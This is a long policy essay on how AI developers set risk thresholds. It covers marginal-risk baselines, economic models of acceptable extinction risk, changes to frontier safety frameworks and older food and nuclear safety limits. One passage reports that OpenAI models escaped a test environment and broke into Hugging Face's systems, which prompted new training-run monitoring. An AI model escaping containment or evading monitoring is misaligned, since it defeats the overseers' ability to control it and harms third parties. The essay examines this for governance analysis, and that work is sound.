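A risk measure also needs a rule for unconfirmed dangers. Laird argues that conventional risk assessment puts the burden of proof on the people at risk, because analysts look for statistically significant evidence of harm but don't ask for equally good evidence of safety. A finding of no evidence of risk may therefore come without any evidence of safety. Developers can choose the opposite default, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter level of protection before establishing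 whether the model needed it. Neither default is neutral, because assuming safety leads to more missed dangers and assuming danger leads to more false alarms.

### Marginal risk and its baselines

AI developers increasingly measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a chosen baseline. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), the baseline might be what humans can do without the model, the models available in some earlier year, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model. A model's total risk is much harder to estimate than its marginal risk, because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances that testers can't reproduce.

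The choice of baseline can decide which models get released. Suppose the yearly risk of some AI catastrophe is 2 per cent, and a rule blocks any model that adds more than two percentage points. A developer wants to release five models in a row, each adding one point to the risk left by the previous one. If the baseline is the risk just before each release, all five models pass and the risk rises to 7 per cent. If the baseline is the risk before the first release, the rule blocks the third model, because it would bring the total increase to three points. Experts who agree about the danger of every model could still disagree about the baseline, because the first option limits only the risk added by each release, while the second limits the total added by all of them.

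A competitor's model is an even more permissive baseline. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangers a developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors:

- **Anthropic** said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Its first policy, in 2023, had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments.
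- **OpenAI** added a similar provision in April 2025. It would have to confirm the other developer's lapse rigorously, announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.
- **Google DeepMind** said it might adjust its recommended security levels if a model's abilities were not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security.
- **Meta** counted a model as reaching its critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur "without this particular model".
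- **Microsoft** considered how much a model adds to tools that people already have, including models that anyone can download.
- **Amazon** asked whether a model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other companies' models.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave detailed reasons. Anthropic said the extra risk from its own model would be small in such a case, and OpenAI said another developer's lapse would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. This argument is sensible up to a point. If a terrorist can already get the same help elsewhere, a company that withholds its model may give up a lot of benefit without protecting anyone. Williams and colleagues add that companies may worry about falling behind, although none of the frameworks mentioned this.

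The argument depends on facts that a company will struggle to check, such as what its competitor's model can do, whether the competitor has protections it hasn't disclosed, and how criminals would respond. A terrorist might not know which model is the most dangerous and might use the most famous one instead. He might also get further with two models than with either alone. Accidents are even harder to fit into the argument, because the number of people who receive harmful medical advice from a model depends on how many people use it, whatever competitors are doing. And if each of two models has an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 per cent.

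Even with perfect information, the baseline lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its competitor helps, but if every company made the same promise, they could all end up only slightly more protective than the worst one. Williams and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where it's hard to imagine a company persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulators do compare systems, but they require a new one to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art.

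The clearest example from Williams and colleagues involves asbestos mining. A worker has jobs at five mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can truthfully say that he would have died even if it had protected him, so the marginal risk from each mine is zero. Some courts would still hold each company liable because they would be applying a different aim, that nobody should contribute to a serious harm. A company that measures only its marginal risk can't tell when it has violated that aim.

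### Jones's model

Thresholds usually leave out benefits. Economists can include them by measuring benefits and dangers on a single scale, called utility, and asking how much danger the benefits are worth. Charles Jones did this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024.

In the simplest version of Jones's model, society chooses how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption per person by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction. If humanity survives, people enjoy the higher consumption for ever. Jones admits that his risk figures are "completely made up".

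Jones then weighs the benefit of one more year of AI against a 1 per cent chance of losing everything that makes life worth living. He values that loss using a ratio, *v*, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. US estimates put a year of life at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is about 6 today. Another year of AI therefore costs the equivalent of 6 per cent of consumption (1 per cent times 6) and adds 10 per cent. Society should continue until *v* reaches 10, when the cost equals the benefit.

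*v* rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for additional money. How quickly it rises depends on the curvature of utility, which Jones calls γ (gamma). To someone who is twice as rich, an extra dollar is worth half as much when γ is 1, a quarter as much when γ is 2, and an eighth as much when γ is 3. In the results below, *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's level.

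| γ | Value of a year of life, *v* | Consumption when *v* reaches 10 | Years of AI | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln *c* | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7*c* − 1 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5*c*² − 0.5 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

So the extinction risk worth taking falls from one in three to one in fifty, although the AI and its dangers are exactly the same in all three rows. The only difference is how much extra wealth matters to people who are already fairly well off. (The facts matter too. If the yearly extinction risk were 2 per cent, another year would cost 12 per cent of consumption to gain 10, and society should never start, whichever row it believes.)

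Economists can estimate γ by studying how people save and gamble with money. But in making those choices, households aren't telling anyone how much risk of extinction to accept. If an adviser sets γ at 1 and gives a minister only the final figure, the adviser has decided how much survival is worth compared with wealth, which is the kind of trade-off Christiano reserves for citizens. Jones instead publishes all the rows and says he isn't offering a sharp answer.

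The average also hides disagreement between rich and poor people. Jones points out that poor people would be more willing to gamble, because extra consumption is worth more to them. When γ is 2, *v* is 2.5 for someone with half the average US consumption and 13 for someone with twice the average. With a limit of 10, the first person would want to run the AI and the second would want to switch it off immediately. An analyst who starts from *v* = 6 has chosen to use the average American's value for both of them, and for billions of people who are much poorer than either.

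Jones also has a richer model in which society faces the extinction risk only once, when it adopts the AI. In this model, society should adopt the AI if the risk is below a cut-off. He compares 10 per cent growth with a "singularity" that makes everyone infinitely rich at once, and asks what happens if AI also halves the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, half the death rate |
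|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Even infinite wealth makes little difference in the lower rows. When γ is 2, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. Moving from 6 to 7 would justify at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction. Jones's cut-off is half of that, because ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would deliver part of the gain anyway.

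Longer lives matter much more than higher consumption in this calculation. Extra years don't lose their value the way extra money does, and they are in the same units as the lives that extinction would take. An analyst who counts AI's benefits only as consumption will therefore recommend far more caution than one who also counts the years of life that better medicine could add.

Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the cut-off, depending on how AI affects death rates. With infinite wealth and γ at 2, discounting the future less lowers the cut-off from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI has no effect on death rates, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the cut-off from 30 to 91 per cent, because future generations would live longer too. People who say they care about the long term would also need to say how they expect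 AI to affect death rates.

Jones ends with a limitation of measuring risk by expected deaths. His model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He notes that many people disagree, and that their view could lead to more cautious cut-offs.

### Counting different people and different benefits

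Later work has reached very different conclusions by changing what goes into the measure. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones asked how much to spend on making AI safer, an option his earlier model left out. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. He concluded that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considered, even if future generations count for nothing. For comparison, he estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

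*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also examines how much society should pay to avoid the danger. In one scenario the long-run risk of extinction seems almost negligible, but a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would still give up a substantial share of consumption to eliminate it. Faster growth makes this planner willing to pay more, because extinction would destroy a richer future. In Jones's first model, by contrast, faster growth from AI was a reason to accept more risk, because growth was the benefit of taking that risk.

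In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts only people alive now and, in his simplest model, only their remaining years of life. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could extend this to about 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. On these assumptions, launching it immediately raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400).

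This figure is the risk below which life expectancy would rise, and Bostrom doesn't present it as an acceptable level of risk. It also depends on his assumptions, and if the technology added only 20 years of life, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent. Bostrom's later models include a discount rate. Applying his medium rate of 3 per cent a year to the simple model, with constant death rates, lowers the 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. He also allows for the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. For many settings, the best policy in his models is to build the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

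In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, critics said that counting life-years leaves out much of what ordinary people value, such as their children and the survival of the world after them. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the narrow view all things considered, but that it could be part of a more complicated ethics and is worth examining separately. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he should have more reason than most to welcome a rushed cure for ageing. He is only one person, but his reaction shows that someone can gain from a policy by Bostrom's measure and still not want it.

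### Would several measures solve the problem?

Experts still have reason to measure risk. Without a measure, a regulator would have to compare dangers by instinct, and her instincts also contain value judgements, which are harder for others to inspect. Reporting several measures is more practical than abandoning measurement. Crouch and Wilson suggested this for coal, arguing that a good analyst should show the decision-maker both deaths per ton and deaths per miner and let him choose.

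This would help a lot in the examples above. A minister who sees Jones's three rows side by side will want to know what γ is, and can then ask whether voters share the view behind a particular value. A public that sees both one percentage point per release and five points in total can object to the second number. Risk management standards also allow this, since, as Ziosi and colleagues note, they don't require analysts to express a risk as a single value.

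Laird doubts that it would be enough. An unimaginative analyst could follow every professional standard and still overlook relevant measures. He also thinks that risk assessment inherits from cost-benefit analysis a preference for totals over concentrated dangers to small groups, so measures of those dangers are more likely to be missing. Analysts can leave out measures just as they can leave out policies, and another National Academies example shows how the two problems combine. In the 1970s, analysts compared the risks of generating electricity from coal and from nuclear power without considering slower growth in demand. Adding more measures to that comparison would not have helped someone who wanted the country to use less electricity.

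A regulator who has seen five risk measures still needs a single rule for deciding which models may go on sale. She could require a model to pass all five, which would favour caution, or at least one, which would favour release. She could also weight them, but would then have to decide how much each one matters.

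## Which dangers do AI developers' thresholds cover, and who chose them?

AI developers themselves wrote the first rules about which models are too dangerous to release. Anthropic and OpenAI each published a frontier safety framework in late 2023, and sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to have one. If a company's framework doesn't list a danger, that danger can't trigger safeguards or a halt under it, however serious it becomes. Whoever writes the list therefore has some of the power of a person who sets the agenda for a vote, although no vote takes place.

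### Five developers' thresholds

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, compares twelve of these policies. The dangers they cover most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, but they differ on which others they include. The table below uses Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's of April 2025 and, for the other three companies, the versions that METR compared in December 2025.

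| Developer | Dangers covered | Example of a threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | AI could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost | Closer monitoring of AI development, ambitious security projects, published risk reports |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | A model with tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
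| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | A model helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Stronger security and safeguards, with a halt under some conditions |
| Meta | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | A model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Meta stops development if it cannot reduce the danger |
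| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | Scores on quantitative tests | Safeguards, with no release under some conditions |

Developers differ more in how they respond to dangers than in which dangers they cover. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate research, a developer should be able to argue strongly that nobody, including teams backed by powerful states and the developer's own chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting this standard on its own.

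OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) looks stricter. It has two levels, High and Critical. A High model makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified suitable safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, notes that the company had not yet specified them. The length of a halt would therefore depend partly on how quickly OpenAI writes its own standard.

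People inside the companies decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders approves the threat models (descriptions of how a model could lead to harm) and recommends what to do. Senior management can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must also approve.

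### Why these dangers?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published a general justification for covering only some dangers. It argues that frameworks are especially valuable for risks with four features:

- The model adds to the danger instead of just replacing an equally useful tool.
- The harm could be severe and widespread, such as serious injury to many people or tens of billions of dollars in damage.
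- There is a credible path to the harm, even if it is unlikely.
- The harm could be sudden or irreversible.

The argument depends largely on the last feature. A government can watch a harm that builds up slowly and respond to it, but there may be no second chance after a terrorist releases a new virus. Someone therefore needs to decide beforehand what would make a company stop.

The Forum also argues that governments around the world generally recognise these dangers, while cultural factors may affect how people see other AI risks. Dangers that almost everyone wants to avoid, such as a pandemic, are a reasonable place for a company with no public mandate to start. But starting there means the frameworks are least likely to cover the harms that people disagree about, and Christiano wants to leave aims to citizens mainly because they disagree about values.

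OpenAI uses five similar tests, which it says are partly based on Meta's framework. A danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### What the tests leave out

If AI put 4 million people who each earned $50,000 a year out of work, they would lose a total of $200 billion a year, which would pass OpenAI's test for severity. The job losses would probably fail the last test, because layoffs take time and governments can respond with benefits or retraining. They might also fail the measurability test, since questioning a model in a laboratory can't show how many people employers will dismiss.

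Surveillance fails to qualify for a different reason. A government that used AI to read everyone's messages might not kill anyone, and it might spend less on police. OpenAI defines severe harm in terms of casualties and economic damage, so a loss of privacy or political freedom counts only if it leads to one of those. The same is true of concentrated power. A ruler could become impossible to remove if machines replaced the soldiers and officials who might have refused orders. That harm would be extremely hard to reverse and could plausibly have all four of the Forum's features, yet none of the twelve policies lists it as a danger in its own right.

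Anthropic comes closest to covering the danger of an AI company gaining too much power. One reason it gives for its threshold on automated research is the risk of a rapid disruption to the global balance of power, and its recommendations for the industry include controls on insiders. But these are aimed at catastrophic misuse. If an AI company gradually and lawfully became more powerful than the governments meant to regulate it, that alone wouldn't cross any of Anthropic's thresholds.

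Developers could have listed more dangers. METR's comparison shows that NVIDIA includes unlawful discrimination at scale, and that Cohere, a Canadian developer, includes child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. Both companies seem to think a framework can cover harms other than mass death.

Developers address some harms that their frameworks leave out. OpenAI's public policy agenda (2026) has sections on workforce transition, youth safety and deepfakes, and Anthropic says it deals with harms outside its policy through its usage rules and its research on societal impacts. A capability threshold may be a bad tool for managing unemployment, which depends on what employers do over many years. But the companies have promised much stronger responses to the dangers on their lists. OpenAI says it will halt development if a model's cyber capabilities are dangerous enough, and it has made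 no similar promise about a model that would put millions of people out of work.

Some citizens may want such a promise. For instance, they might accept slower medical progress in exchange for a release schedule that gives workers time to retrain. A developer could follow such a schedule, since companies already release models in stages for safety reasons. So this looks like a feasible option that nobody put on the list, as the second of the three claims about experts requires.

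### Wording that moves the line

The wording of a threshold also determines how severe a listed danger must become before the developer has to act. One criticism of Meta's framework is that the word "uniquely" makes its threshold harder to reach whenever a rival releases a similar model. But the word is useful, because without it Meta might have to stop work on a model that only repeats what is in a chemistry textbook.

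The thresholds for automated research are harder to compare. Anthropic considers its threshold crossed if AI can replace its research staff, or if AI has probably doubled the rate of progress from the fastest sustained rate seen without it. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times.

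OpenAI's Critical threshold requires either a superhuman AI researcher or a much larger speed-up than Anthropic's rule does. To meet the speed-up condition, OpenAI must complete a model generation, such as the step from o1 to o3, in about four weeks, a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. If AI tripled the speed of research, Anthropic's rule on speed would apply but OpenAI's wouldn't. If "several months" means three, OpenAI could produce about three new generations before meeting its speed-up condition.

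Anthropic changed the wording of its threshold in July 2026. If AI tools doubled the speed of research while a chip shortage halved it, progress would continue at its usual pace. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement and a steady trend might simply continue. That makes sense for this purpose. But someone more worried about people losing their understanding of AI research would care how much of the work machines were doing, even if the overall pace hadn't changed. They could accept all of Anthropic's facts and still want a threshold that would be crossed earlier.

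### Continuing by default

Under all of these frameworks, developers continue unless something triggers a stop, so the fallback in the setter model is more AI development. The Forum calls this an "if-then" structure and says it avoids both "premature investment in safeguards" and dangerous delays. OpenAI's advisory group tries to recommend actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

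Medicine has the opposite default. A company can't sell a new drug until it has persuaded a regulator that the drug is safe enough and works. Neither default is neutral, as with the burden of proof in risk assessment. Testing a model's abilities can't settle who should lose out while the evidence is unclear.

For the dangers on their lists, the companies have now partly taken on the burden of showing that a model is below the threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic began to require an affirmative argument that a model was far enough from a threshold, instead of relying on tests it had chosen in advance. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. For other dangers, the burden is still on whoever wants the developer to stop.

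### Who changed the rules?

Developers describe their frameworks as living documents, and they have changed them often.

| Date | Developer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Publishes its first policy, with a commitment to pause if safeguards aren't ready |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Adds a threshold for AI research; early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own now prompt more tests instead of stricter safeguards |
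| April 2025 | OpenAI | Drops persuasion and moves nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats that its stricter security standard must stop |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds harmful manipulation |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Replaces its commitment to pause with narrower, conditional ones |
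| August 2026 | OpenAI | Starts rewriting its framework |

OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows that technical expertise settles little about which dangers a developer should track. The company's first framework tracked the danger that a model could become extremely good at changing people's minds. In April 2025, OpenAI removed this category, saying that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed "solutions at a systemic or societal level". It kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning and continued to investigate influence operations. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split over the new framework as a whole. Some praised its clearer risk categories, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, were worried. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI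 was downgrading or excluding key areas of risk.

Five months later, Google DeepMind put manipulation on its list. Both companies employ experts on language models, but they reached opposite conclusions about whether this danger belongs in a framework. OpenAI's stated reason was mainly about what counts as severe, though the companies may also have disagreed about the evidence. Someone who thinks a stolen election is as bad as a terrorist attack would reject OpenAI's reason without disputing any fact about the models.

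OpenAI (2026) listed harmful manipulation as a risk again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to explain how the company complies with new laws in California and the European Union. The framework mentions election interference but describes OpenAI's approach to manipulation as "exploratory". It sets out levels of ability that a model might reach for weapons and cyberattacks, but not for manipulation. OpenAI says it may be better to monitor for manipulation after release than to test for it beforehand.

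### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's change in February 2026 was more important. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company had promised from the start to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. The new policy keeps a promise to delay in only two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research:

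- If Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with a similar model can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic wouldn't have a clear lead, and its competitors wouldn't all be safe. Anthropic no longer has to pause in cases outside the two promises, but it says in its current policy that it would "strongly consider" doing so, and it stresses in its revision log (2026) that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

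Anthropic's reason was that total risk depends on every developer. It said that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

Part of this argument is a forecast, which other experts can check. If a company paused, its competitors might be shamed into stopping too, or they might just take its customers. But the argument also depends on the view that a company should aim for the lowest total risk, even if that means building something dangerous itself. Someone who thinks, like the courts in the asbestos example, that nobody should contribute to a catastrophe could accept the forecast and still want Anthropic to stop. So when Anthropic dropped the promise, it was also choosing between these two aims.

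Anthropic published its reasoning for this choice and now promises to say openly when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small. In April 2026, it gave its Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. But under the current rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

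OpenAI says it takes feedback, where appropriate, from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government. The Forum says developers regularly talk to people in academia, government and industry. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes asking members of the public which dangers should be on the list.

### How slowing down became an option

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Thousands of people signed it, but the labs kept training them. By autumn 2026, a leading developer was talking about slowing down.

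The change began with two events that summer. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, one of its upcoming models, had Critical cyber abilities, a conclusion it had reached the night before. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, and would pause internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules.

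OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August, links both events to the need for stronger safeguards during training. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI also required new monitoring for its most capable training runs, which uses roughly 20 per cent more computing power and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

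The threshold clearly had some effect: a company in a fierce race delayed valuable work because of a rule it had written for itself, which is more than many sceptics of voluntary policies would have expected. But the response didn't quite match the rule. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards for a Critical model. By 1 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical and set out stronger safeguards for its release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

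Eight days later, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought AI labs might need to slow development as research became more automated and monitoring less reliable. In October, the company put "pacing the frontier" on its policy agenda. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for joint action by leading labs and for government measures to change incentives, help with monitoring and encourage international cooperation. OpenAI said it would share concrete proposals soon.

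Campaigners had proposed slowing down more than three years earlier, but the idea gained much more force when a developer found a reason for it in its own tests. Outsiders could hardly have found it, because they had no access to Astra. This resembles the problem Bachrach and Baratz described, in which an issue can be widely known and still not come up for a decision.

OpenAI also wants pacing for a particular reason, so that safety can keep up with capabilities. That reason covers a pause to improve monitoring, but not a pause to protect jobs or to give voters time to decide whether they want this technology at all. If legislators start from OpenAI's draft, they may spend their time debating how much development must slow for safety and never discuss other reasons to slow it. They can avoid this if they are free to amend the draft and someone thinks to add other reasons.

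### Does extinction crowd out everything else?

Some critics object to the whole emphasis on catastrophe. When the Future of Life Institute published its letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other AI researchers replied that hypothetical dangers were distracting people from harms already happening. They listed the exploitation of workers, the large-scale taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

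Warnings about existential risk from AI mostly don't seem to distract the public from its immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Overall, participants worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

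That doesn't settle whether attention to catastrophe crowds out attention to other harms inside a company or a legislature, where staff and time are limited. The frameworks provide some evidence that it does. Their tests for severity and suddenness favour attacks and loss of control, and those are the dangers that can make a developer stop. OpenAI defends its high bar by arguing that the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size. But if extinction dropped out of the discussion, companies might write fewer thresholds rather than add ones for job loss.

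Experts are not the only people who worry about extinction. The respondents worried about both kinds of harm, but the frameworks provide for slowing or stopping AI development in response to only one.

### Should developers set the thresholds?

Developers have a strong case for having set the first thresholds. They can experiment on models that nobody else has seen, so they find out about new dangers first. OpenAI told the public about Astra's abilities within a day of reaching its conclusion. A regulator relying on published research would have learned about them much later, perhaps after an attack.

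When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, no public authority had set thresholds like these, and waiting for one to do so would have meant having no thresholds. Some of the rules were bound to be wrong. Anthropic says it still can't specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so a fixed rule could easily have missed new dangers or blocked harmless models. Publishing an imperfect policy and correcting it gave other people something to criticise. GovAI notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union later built on these frameworks.

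The developers do not claim that they should have the final say. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which companies must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. The Forum says inclusive public discussion is needed to decide which trade-offs between risks and benefits are acceptable, because the question involves society's values.

The argument from knowledge holds for much of the work, since nobody else could say whether Astra could break into well-protected systems. But developers can also misjudge their own models. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, by Pachocki's account, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Knowing how a model works also doesn't settle whether a stolen election is bad enough to belong on the list, so a developer's engineers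 should have no more say on that question than anyone else.

Companies had to write their own thresholds because there were no regulators to do it, and in 2023 they may have had little time to consult. Three years later they were still consulting mainly experts, officials and one another, and the lack of regulators doesn't explain that. OpenAI was willing to spend a fifth more computing power on monitoring its models. Asking a few hundred randomly chosen people which dangers should stop a training run would have cost far less, and the company could still have rejected any answer it thought unworkable.

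The thresholds are provisional, but the companies they bind decide when and how to revise them. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. When Astra appeared to reach one, the update wasn't ready. Anthropic had committed to pause in a situation it feared, but changed that commitment before having to test it. Neither case proves bad faith, and both companies have tightened some rules and loosened others. Still, an AI developer can rewrite its own fallback, whereas the setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model had to accept the one fixed by law.

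AI developers have chosen which harms will make them stop. Their frameworks bind only themselves, and a legislature can still pass laws about employment or surveillance, so it would be an exaggeration to say that developers have chosen society's goals. But when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it also chose how to weigh its own contribution to a catastrophe against its competitive position, and citizens had given it no instruction on this.

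## Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

A developer that has listed a danger still has to decide how much risk from it to accept, because the only way to eliminate that risk is not to build the model. Regulators of food and nuclear power faced the same problem decades ago and answered it with numbers, which they arrived at in very different ways.

### Three older numbers

The best-known limit is a one in a million chance of getting cancer, and it began as a way round a statistical problem. In 1958, the US Congress banned food additives that cause cancer in people or animals. But no experiment can prove that a substance never causes cancer. If 100 mice eat a chemical and none develops a tumour, the true risk could still be about 3 per cent. In *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* (1961), Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan of the National Cancer Institute suggested testing high doses, estimating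 the risk at lower ones, and calling a dose "virtually safe" if its estimated risk was small enough. They needed a figure for the calculation and used 1 in 100 million. According to Kathryn Kelly, who later traced the number's history, Mantel said they had pulled it out of a hat.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed the same figure in 1973 for traces of cancer-causing drugs in meat. In 1977, after reading the comments, it chose a lifetime risk of one in a million instead, because it thought the stricter limit would be a burden without doing much more for public health. If all 220 million Americans had eaten meat at the limit, the stricter figure would have allowed about two extra cancers over their lifetimes and the looser one about 220. Anyone could comment on the proposed meat-testing rule, but the FDA decided how many extra cancers were acceptable.

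The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) worked more openly. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, it held workshops, invited public comments on a draft, tried out a provisional version from 1983 and adopted its safety goals in 1986. It first stated two goals without numbers. People near a nuclear plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health, and nuclear power should be about as safe for society as other ways of generating electricity, or safer. The NRC then expressed these goals in numbers. A plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1 per cent to their risk of dying of cancer. Americans had roughly a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first limit came to about 5 in 10 million a year.

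The NRC also had to decide who counted as a neighbour. Koessler and colleagues note that the provisional version included everyone within 50 miles when assessing risk to the wider population. The NRC cut this to 10 miles in the final cancer goal so that people far from the reactor no longer diluted the average.

Britain's limits came out of the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a reactor planned for the Suffolk coast. Experts and objectors gave evidence for 340 days between 1983 and 1985. The inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, thought that public opinion should underlie judgements about nuclear risk, but that people had too little information to form one. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the safety regulator, publish its view of how much risk was tolerable. HSE did so in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* in 1988, a year after the government approved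 the reactor, and revised the document in 1992 after consultation.

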